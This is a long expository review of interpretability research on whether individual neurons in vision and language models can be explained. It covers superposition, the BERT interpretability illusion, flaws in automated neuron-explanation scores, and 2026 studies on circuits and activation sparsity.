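*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a layer of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

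The toy model also assumes that a feature is a direction and that a longer vector means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives counterexamples from language models. Adding one learned vector to a model's activations at four strengths steered the model towards four different tasks. Two vectors that each worked for one task steered it towards an unrelated third when added together. Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, so they may be weak evidence about the features a model forms by itself, but they show that a direction need not have one fixed meaning in later layers.

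### Was the original evidence misread?

Much of the early evidence for superposition in real networks came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata and Olah found a unit in this network that detected cars. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several units that mainly detected dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, reasoning that cars and dogs seldom appear together, so the network could store the car signal in dog units and later units could recover it from the combination of those units.

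Cammarata, who helped to publish that interpretation in 2020, now rejects it. Storing a signal this way is useful only if a later unit reads it back, and Cammarata reports that none does. On the new view, the connections from the car unit to the dog units are ordinary generalisation, because the dog units use parts that cars and dogs share. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the pattern that superposition requires.

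InceptionV1's last layer had been another reason for pessimism, since almost none of its units made sense. Cammarata blames an architecture that overloaded the later layers, and says weak tools for studying those layers made matters worse. Cammarata retrained the network with changes from newer architectures designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's units easy to interpret.

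This is good evidence that the mixing of unrelated things in one unit was avoidable, but it is less clear that superposition was not the cause. Changes that help deep layers learn might also let the network use more of its capacity, which would reduce the need to pack features together. Cammarata's best answer to this objection is a series of networks that differ 300-fold in size. The small networks did not combine unrelated things. Their units were coarser, such as one unit for many kinds of car, where larger networks had separate units for particular cars.

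It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. InceptionV1 only has to distinguish 1,000 classes and its last layer has 1,024 units, so it may never have been short of units there.

Cammarata proposes a process called recursive generalization to explain the neurons that still seem to have several meanings. In this process, a neuron starts with one meaning and extends it in small steps, each of which makes sense given the one before. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

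The most famous polysemantic unit responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The article also reports sceptical replies from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work.

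Hilton's objection and Cammarata's claim could both be right, because it is possible to understand each neuron without understanding the network. Cammarata's account also allows for distributed representations. If a small network has one unit for all cars, it must combine that unit with others to identify a particular model of car, much as the three units above together locate the dot. Each neuron can then have a clear label while the more specific concept is spread over many of them. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts in language models. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

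### Compression between neurons instead of inside them

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects large transformers to compress features in the residual stream roughly as superposition describes, but not in their MLP neurons.

One reason is that the residual stream requires much more compression. In Qwen3-8B, 442,368 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 108 neurons per dimension, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, however clean each neuron is.

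Another reason is noise. In the toy model, ReLU removes interference as the features are read back. MLP neurons can do the same for the stream, because their nonlinearity can suppress weak, accidental inputs. If the neurons themselves stored overlapping features, their outputs would add more interference. Linsefors thinks this would build up to too much noise, and that the effort of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra features.

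The last reason comes from VPD, a method that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed to split a network's weights into simpler parts. They found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than neurons. If the blocks computed many more things than they had neurons, one would expect more parts than neurons. However, a method that merged or missed small parts would also give a low count.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, re-examined a small model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. They found that the model mixed its inputs through a noisy residual stream, and concluded that it was probably not performing more separate computations than it had neurons. This casts doubt on one of the apparent demonstrations that neurons can share computations in this way.

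*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines how interference affects connections. Even if every component of a transformer had one clear meaning, the components would communicate through a stream with too few dimensions, so some would appear to have strong connections that do nothing useful or even do harm. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers in the same programme found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text. A researcher who explained a neuron by its strongest connections could therefore be wrong even if the neuron had only one meaning. Unlike Linsefors, Turner and colleagues regard neurons as polysemantic.

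### Observations that would separate the accounts

Superposition and recursive generalization can produce neurons with identical lists of top examples, but the two should look different during training. If recursive generalization is at work, a neuron's meanings grow out of one another, and saved copies of the network should contain the intermediate steps, as with "diy". A second meaning could appear with no link to the first under superposition, because the network packs unrelated features together to save room. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture, followed the least legible units he could find, and saw them take on meanings related to the ones they already had. That favours recursive generalization, but he relied on his own judgement to decide which meanings were related.

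People are good at finding a link between two things after the fact, so a proposed link needs a test that could fail. If the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape, it should respond to V shapes in images with neither cats nor cars, and only weakly to cats when the V is hidden. One could also show raters pairs of meanings from the same neuron, mixed with pairs drawn at random from different neurons. If the raters found the random pairs just as related, the links they saw would not explain why one neuron responds to both meanings.

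If superposition is the cause, features that share a neuron should seldom occur in the same input, because overlap causes problems only when features are active together. Related meanings usually occur together more often than chance, so features that share a neuron should usually be unrelated. There may be exceptions, such as "diy" and "do it yourself", which might be related but rarely appear in the same sentence because writers choose one or the other. Researchers could measure directly how often features occur together in the training data.

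Training the same network from several random starting points would also help tell the two explanations apart. Under superposition, a network can pack unrelated features together in many almost equally good ways, so a car-detecting neuron might also detect dogs in one network and clocks in another. If meanings spread to related things, the combinations should vary less, or at least stay within the same group of related features. Changing the size of the network gives another test. Smaller networks should mix more unrelated features under superposition, while under Cammarata's account their neurons should have broader meanings. His image networks fit the second prediction, but a comparable series of language models would be more informative because language has far more rare features.

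The most direct evidence for superposition in neurons would be a circuit that uses it. Researchers would have to find a feature spread over neurons with other meanings, identify the later neurons that recover it, and show that erasing only that combination of activations removes the feature while leaving the neurons' other meanings intact. This would also count against Linsefors's view, provided that the later neurons read the feature from the MLP neurons' combined output and not from a copy already in the residual stream. The model with 50 neurons shows how easily these two sources can be confused.

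## How descriptions of single neurons go wrong

A neuron's label depends on how researchers arrived at it. They usually describe a neuron in four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text or images and record the neuron's activation on each input.
2. Keep the inputs with the highest activations, often only ten or so.
3. Name what these inputs have in common, or have a language model name it.
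4. Use the name to predict the neuron's activation on new inputs, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

Only the fourth step can show that a name is wrong, and researchers have often skipped it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that many claims about single neurons rested only on pictures or other qualitative evidence.

Pictures can mislead even when the method works as intended. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Huszár (2017), in which a neuron responds to images of random noise, like the static on an old television. Some methods construct an ideal input for a neuron instead of searching for a real one. For this neuron, they may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the most likely value for each pixel taken separately. Real noise is almost never grey all over, so the square looks nothing like the images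 the neuron responds to.

### A label that changes with the text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron can seem to mean something different in each collection of text. They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at the sentence's opening marker and treated each number as a neuron.

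Among the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of a song. Among the question-answering passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, the top sentences were about characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone who used only one collection could have given the neuron a clear label, but the three labels would have had nothing in common.

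To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues made lists of ten sentences and had two people look for a pattern in each. Some lists contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction, and some a random selection of sentences. The annotators did not know which lists were random selections. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the lists for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions, and 14 percent of the random selections. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

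The experiment shows how easily a list of top examples leads to a convincing label. It does not show that MLP neurons are no better than random directions, because its "neurons" are entries of a layer's output vector, which in principle has no privileged basis.

### Why almost any direction seems to have a meaning

Bolukbasi and colleagues give a geometric explanation. As in the late layers of image networks, similar inputs have similar vectors, so sentences on one topic form a cluster. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, and a linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from.

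A made-up example with two dimensions shows what follows from this. Each row gives the position of a cluster of sentences, and each column can serve as a neuron:

| Collection | Topic | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | 3 | 5 |
| Questions | Mathematics | 0 | 6 |
| Encyclopedia | Battles | 3 | −5 |
| Encyclopedia | Rivers | 1 | −4 |

The first coordinate is highest for songs in the questions and for battles in the encyclopedia. The second is highest for mathematics in the questions and for rivers in the encyclopedia. Neither coordinate detects any of these topics. They rank highest because some cluster in each dataset always lies furthest along any direction.

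The measurements weakly support this account. If the patterns come from clusters, the top sentences for a neuron should lie about as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored the overlap between these two sets of distances on a scale from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.026 for directions where the annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are very low.

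Unusual sentences add to the problem. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of Quora sentences filled 48 percent of all the top-ten places. However, the patterns still changed from one collection to another after the researchers removed these sentences. The annotators were also unreliable, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6.

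Some directions did have a meaning that held in every collection. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections. That is still far more than expected by chance, because the trend would have to occur by chance four times, but it means that most trends found in one collection don't carry over to all the others.

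This illusion comes mainly from a weak method that uses narrow text and only the most extreme examples. It also comes partly from how BERT represents topics, since a topic can be a cluster without a direction of its own. It does not depend on neurons correcting or replacing one another. An obvious remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, and checked that the top examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. Later researchers also test labels on random text, which catches more of these errors, but no sample covers all the text a model might process.

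### Scores that overlook weak activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated all four steps. They had GPT-4 describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 such neurons. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain, GPT-4 received passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to guess the activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between the guesses s and the real activations a:

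score = E[(s − E[s]) · (a − E[a])] / (σ_s · σ_a)

Here E is an average over tokens and σ is a standard deviation. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and a score of 0 means the two are unrelated.

Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 percent, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. Cammarata, who started the project, estimates that about 1.7 percent of neurons are interpretable by its most generous measure. OpenAI reported in a summary of the paper that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote.

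Even a high score can hide a lot, because strong activations dominate a correlation. Suppose a passage has ten tokens:

| | Three tokens | Two tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Guess | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation used to make these guesses misses two of the five tokens on which the neuron fires, yet it scores 0.985. Weak activations may be far more common than strong ones in ordinary text, so a description with a nearly perfect score could be wrong about most of the neuron's activations.

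Cammarata describes a neuron in a newer model that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. The label "Titanic" fits the strongest activations but is too narrow for the weaker ones. Two tools' descriptions of a neuron can also disagree because they are based on different parts of the neuron's activation range. *NeuronScope* (2026) compares its descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with those of an older method. For one neuron, the older description was about parts of certain U.S. names, and the newer one was about the single token "Rolla". Both could be right if "Rolla" produces the strongest activations and other names produce weaker ones.

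The low scores of 2023 had more than one cause. They rose when OpenAI used a more capable model to write the explanations, or had GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its first attempt, so the method of writing explanations was partly responsible. They also rose when the researchers trained the model under study with a different activation function, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in how GPT-2 represents things.

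Newer tools score much better. Weak activations also may not matter much. Tigges and colleagues found that removing most weak activations from a 2026 model did only modest harm. If that holds generally, a description of strong activations, though incomplete, covers most of what the rest of the network uses.

### False positives, false negatives and causes

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 highest-scoring explanations. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5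 judge whether the explanation covered them.

Neurons fired on 64 percent of the examples that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50 percent of the examples on which the neurons fired. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Still, the explanations were informative, since their F1 score, which combines the two percentages, averaged 0.56, while explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00.

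Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 did not go with a higher F1 score. The correlation between the two was −0.1. Huang and colleagues trace this to how Bills and colleagues chose the test passages. Each score used ten passages, of which five contained the neuron's strongest activations and five were random. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can expose the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If a share n of all passages contain it, the probability of this is

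1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the mistake goes undetected 99.5 percent of the time, even though the explanation is wrong about half the cases it covers.

Huang and colleagues' test may be too strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing. A weak activation that barely affects later layers therefore counts as much as a strong one, and some of the false negatives may be weak activations that matter little.

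They also tested whether the neurons have the effects that the explanations suggest. They used tasks that the model always got right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer this way.

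That result alone does not prove that the labels are wrong, because other neurons may also carry the year. The test also counts only changes in the final answer, so a neuron that changes the scores slightly appears to have no effect. In other models, single neurons can have large effects. Ahmad and colleagues found this for true-or-false verdicts, though they had selected those neurons for their effects, not their labels.

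Poor results are harder to excuse when explanations are used to choose groups of neurons. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons at random, by the score of an explanation that named the concept, and by how closely their activations tracked the concept. They then changed the same number of neurons from the top of each ranking. On every task except numbers, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect, and in the first layer the top 20 percent accounted for 80 percent of it. So the network contained neurons that carried these concepts, but the explanations failed to identify them. Redundancy cannot account for the difference, because the groups were the same size.

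These experiments also provide evidence of a mixed code. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from several neurons at once whether a phrase fitted an explanation. Its F1 score was 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar explanations, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from one layer. Many neurons evidently carried information about a concept that their labels did not mention. A better tool can correct the false positives and false negatives, but a description of one neuron cannot show where else the network stores the same information.

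### What excites a neuron and what it adds

All the descriptions so far concern the inputs that make a neuron fire, and they can leave out its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one where the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one where it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of this neuron from 2024, which covers only when it activates, does not contain the word "John".

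This neuron does the same thing on both prompts, even though password cracking and the Bible are unrelated. Its inputs alone make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron. Two prompts can't show that this is its only function, but they do show that unrelated inputs are weak evidence of unrelated functions.

The sign of the activation is a second source of error. The neuron is gated, and when its gate is open, its activation is negative. It therefore adds its output vector in reverse, and this reversed vector promotes "John". Someone who looked up which words the output vector itself promotes would miss the name too, just as they could miss "again" with Gerstner and Schütze's neuron.

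Timing can also hide a neuron's function. A language model predicts the next token, so a neuron may fire just before the word it relates to. Cammarata reports that the Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool used only the preceding text. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat".

These mistakes come mostly from weak tools, and researchers have begun to correct them. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a method in which a language model receives lists of the tokens that activate a unit, the tokens the unit promotes and the tokens it suppresses, then writes one or two sentences about what activates the unit and what effect it has. The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens often include random words, which the language model has to filter out. The method should work best for late neurons like the one for "John", because early neurons affect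 the output mainly through later components.

Interdependence also limits what an improved description can explain. Before the neuron can respond, earlier components have to detect the program or the Gospel and bring that information to the neuron's position in the text. "Adds John" correctly describes the neuron but leaves out how the model arrived at the name.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

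Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to state their claims so that an experiment could contradict them. They were especially wary of striking pictures, which encourage people to assume that a neuron always behaves as it does in the picture, that it handles a distinct part of the task, and that the rest of the network works in the same way. They showed how to improve a claim about feature-selective neurons, which respond to one feature, such as curves, more than to others:

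| Version | Claim | What is wrong or right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks will contain selective neurons | Such neurons could exist by chance or without being useful |
| Average | If the network needs selective neurons, removing them will lower accuracy | An experiment could contradict it, but it offers no rival explanation |
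| Strong | Removing a curve neuron will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity; if the network relies on combinations instead, removing a combination that represents curves will do more damage | The results can decide between two explanations |

Many automatic explanations are too vague to reach even the third level. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 percent of the automatic explanations from 2023. The explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" is also ambiguous. If the neuron fires on a question mark, one reader could count this as a success and another as an error. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language, because its statements have exact meanings.

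A test also needs a comparison that shows what a meaningless result would look like. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions provided the same kind of comparison. Without them, patterns in 80 percent of the lists would have looked like strong evidence that those neurons had meanings.

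Removing a neuron is a natural way to test its label, but the result is hard to interpret because the rest of the network can compensate. Leavitt and Morcos cite a well-known neuron from 2017 that tracked sentiment, meaning whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion. When other researchers removed it in 2019, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. The label could still accurately describe when the neuron fired, but the experiment refuted the further assumption that the network depended on it. Improving the label would not have revealed this.

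The strong claim in the table has the same problem, because a curve neuron with a backup could fail the test even if it detects curves perfectly. A fairer test of the "John" neuron would measure its direct effect, which should favour "John" over other names on prompts where the answer is "John", but not where it is "Mary".

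## Recent evidence that single neurons can be explained

Most of the poor results for neuron descriptions came from GPT-2 and from tools that examined only what makes a neuron fire. In 2026, researchers at several organisations studied single neurons again with newer models and better tools, and their results were much more encouraging. They measured, among other things, how many neurons a task needs, how many functions a neuron has, and how well a description predicts its activations. Most of these measurements show how clear each neuron is, but only a few can show whether other neurons would compensate if it were removed.

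### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues, at Stanford University and Transluce, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They measured this preference as the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. For each of four sentence types, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs.

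They call a chosen set of neurons a circuit. Let m(S) be the average score when the neurons in S run normally and all the others stay at their average activations. For a circuit C,

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all but C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. Completeness, despite its name, should be 0, which means the other neurons contribute nothing once the circuit is removed.

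About 200 neurons came close to both values in a model with about 459,000 neurons at each position in the text. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no sparser. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the MLP block's output as neurons, which is partly why they favoured autoencoders. Circuits made of those entries had to be about 100 times as large as circuits of actual neurons.

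The rest of the improvement came from a better way of choosing neurons. Ablating every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers estimate its influence from a slope:

influence ≈ (change in activation between the two sentences) × (slope of the score with respect to that activation)

A slope taken at one point can be misleading when the network's functions curve. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the two activations, which is slow and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which takes a single slope from a simplified copy of the network. For each input, the copy holds the attention weights and the normalisation divisors constant. It also makes the function Swish(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), linear by holding σ(z) at its current value.

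For example, Swish reaches its minimum at z = −1.28, where its output is −0.28 and its slope is 0. Multiplying z by the true slope would give the gate no influence. With σ held at 0.22, the estimate is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is exactly what Swish outputs.

RelP also has to divide credit when a gated neuron multiplies two numbers. If they are 3 and 2, the product is 6, and multiplying each number by its slope gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves both figures so that they add up to the actual output of 6.

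The estimates hold attention and normalisation constant, so they leave out two possible routes of self-repair. Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original model, so those tests include both routes.

The completeness test can also reveal whether neurons outside the circuit compensate for its loss. Suppose the intact model scores 4 and the model with every neuron at its average scores 0. If backup neurons could restore the score to 3 when the circuit is disabled, completeness would be 0.75. Attribution would overlook a backup that is inactive in the intact model, but this test can detect one that becomes active once the circuit is disabled. A completeness near 0 therefore suggests that the neurons outside the circuit could do little to replace it.

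However, mean ablation may hide part of a backup neuron's ability to compensate. In the earlier two-neuron self-repair example, the output differs by 2 between inputs 1 and 3. When neuron A is set to zero, B preserves the whole difference, but when A is set to its mean, B preserves only half. The test also removes the whole circuit at once, so it cannot show whether neurons inside the circuit compensate for one another.

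Arora and colleagues ranked the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 of those connections to reach a faithfulness of over 80 percent. A list of labelled neurons would leave out all of these connections.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then gave the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with a large influence and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These formed six groups, which they named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

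They tested the groups by multiplying their activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected from its label. Scaling could change the model's top answer for five of the six groups. The exception was the "state" group, perhaps because other neurons carried the same information or because the group contributed little.

One "say a capital" neuron in layer 23, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a large effect by itself. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value, and for more than half of the 50 questions this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. In those cases, later neurons did not make up for the change.

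The six groups cover only 9 percent of the influential neurons, and the researchers chose these neurons partly because their descriptions made sense. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Counting each side of a neuron separately

A gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, so researchers call the positive and negative sides of its activation its two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

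Counting poles separately is reasonable because they have opposite effects, but these percentages would be lower for whole neurons. If 90 percent of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have two jobs, one for each pole.

Even a single pole can combine two situations, because an activation is positive when the gate and up-projection values are both positive or both negative. Gerstner and Schütze point out that different sign combinations can have quite different functions.

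The percentage also depends on which activations count. Cammarata reports that including weak activations, such as the Titanic neuron's responses to other voyages, tends to add related jobs more than it makes a neuron unintelligible. A rule can set the cutoff at a fixed percentage of tokens or at a fraction of the neuron's highest activation, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose two neurons process the same 1,000 tokens:

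| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with an activation of 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Tokens with an activation of 1 | 95 | 50 |
| Selected as the strongest 3 percent of tokens | 5 strong, 25 weak | 30 strong |
| Selected as at least half the maximum | 5 strong | 50 strong |

If both neurons respond strongly to one topic and weakly to a broader range, A has one clear function under the second rule but looks mixed under the first. Cammarata prefers to use each neuron's natural range instead of applying one standard to all. That may describe individual neurons better, but it makes the 90 percent figure harder for others to reproduce.

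There is also no agreed definition of one job. A neuron that responds to closely related idioms in two languages could count as having one job or two. Cammarata cares more about whether the things that share a neuron are related. He examined some smaller samples more closely, and among their strong activations, about 97 percent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and included the overall score because early reviewers wanted a rough number. The essay's assessment is still very different from the result of a 2023 study, which rated how well people could interpret the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0. Both the models and the methods of judging changed, so the two results do not show how much of the improvement comes from each.

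The 90 percent estimate is only about whether a neuron has a clear function, not whether the network needs it. Two neurons could both detect only the Titanic, and the network might need just one of them. A backup neuron that doesn't activate on ordinary text has no activations to classify, however important it would be after an ablation.

### Which activations the model needs

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small blocks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token.

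For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, and perplexity would rise from about 7.4 to 7.8.

The result shows that most weak activations contribute little to the next prediction, even jointly. It does not mean that 92.2 percent of the neurons are useless, because a different set is weak on each token. Removing neurons one at a time can hide redundancy, but this experiment removed all the weak activations together, so they could not compensate for one another. The strong neurons could still adjust. The 2.9 percent is the damage left after any self-repair, so some weak activations may do work that later neurons take over when those activations are removed.

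Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The more extreme the activation, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely the researchers could describe it.

### Roles and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues grouped cases in which a neuron had similar connections to earlier and later neurons into what they call modes. This let them judge the neuron's meaning by more than the similarity of the texts that activate it. Texts about unrelated subjects can belong to the same mode, as one would expect for the "John" neuron.

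Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that produced nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

This method accounts for interdependence because it treats what happens before and after a neuron as part of the neuron's role. However, a mode describes the neuron's partners in the intact network, so it does not show which neurons would take over if one of those partners were removed.

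AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. In the detection test, a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

This is a strong result, but the comparison is easy because random text contains few near misses. Even the flawed "days of the week" description from GPT-2 would usually pass. A fairly accurate judge can also produce mostly false positives when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 percent of passages and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but would also flag 495 of the other 9,900. The neuron would fire in only 16 percent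 of the flagged passages, which matters if someone wants to use descriptions to search a large body of text.

The simulation test is more demanding. A language model used the description to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predictions could repair. The predictions repaired 73 percent of the restorable damage, but their share of the total damage may be lower. If ablation raised the loss by 10 units and 8 were restorable, the predictions would recover 5.84 units, or 58 percent of the total.

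Unlike the correlations used in 2023, this score weights each mistake by its consequences. A description loses credit for missing a weak but important activation, but not for missing a harmless one. The test is less informative about neurons with effective backups, because ablating those neurons does little damage. It shows that a description can replace much of a neuron's contribution while the rest of the network stays the same, but it does not measure what the rest would do without that neuron.

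In another test, new texts written with the help of the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions do more than summarise a list of examples, since a description that only fitted its examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones.

### A smaller share but a larger number

All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, of which 17 were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, they measured how many neurons they had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent.

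In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The other families showed smaller increases:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
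|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also corrected the original figure of 7.8 percent, which excluded the shared expert because Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the neurons that run on each token. When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together, keeping 12 percent of them was enough to stay within the limit.

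These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function. A network could use 286,000 neurons on a token, each with a clear label. But the results do show that clear labels for individual neurons may not provide a simple explanation, since 286,000 labels are too many for anyone to read to understand how the network processes one token.

The contrast with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement is smaller than it looks. Arora and colleagues only had to preserve the difference between two logits, while a limit on the overall loss requires the model to keep predicting all kinds of words well. Arora and colleagues also fixed the other neurons at their average activations, which preserves everything those neurons contribute regardless of the input. The sparsity tests set the other neurons to zero, which removed that contribution too.

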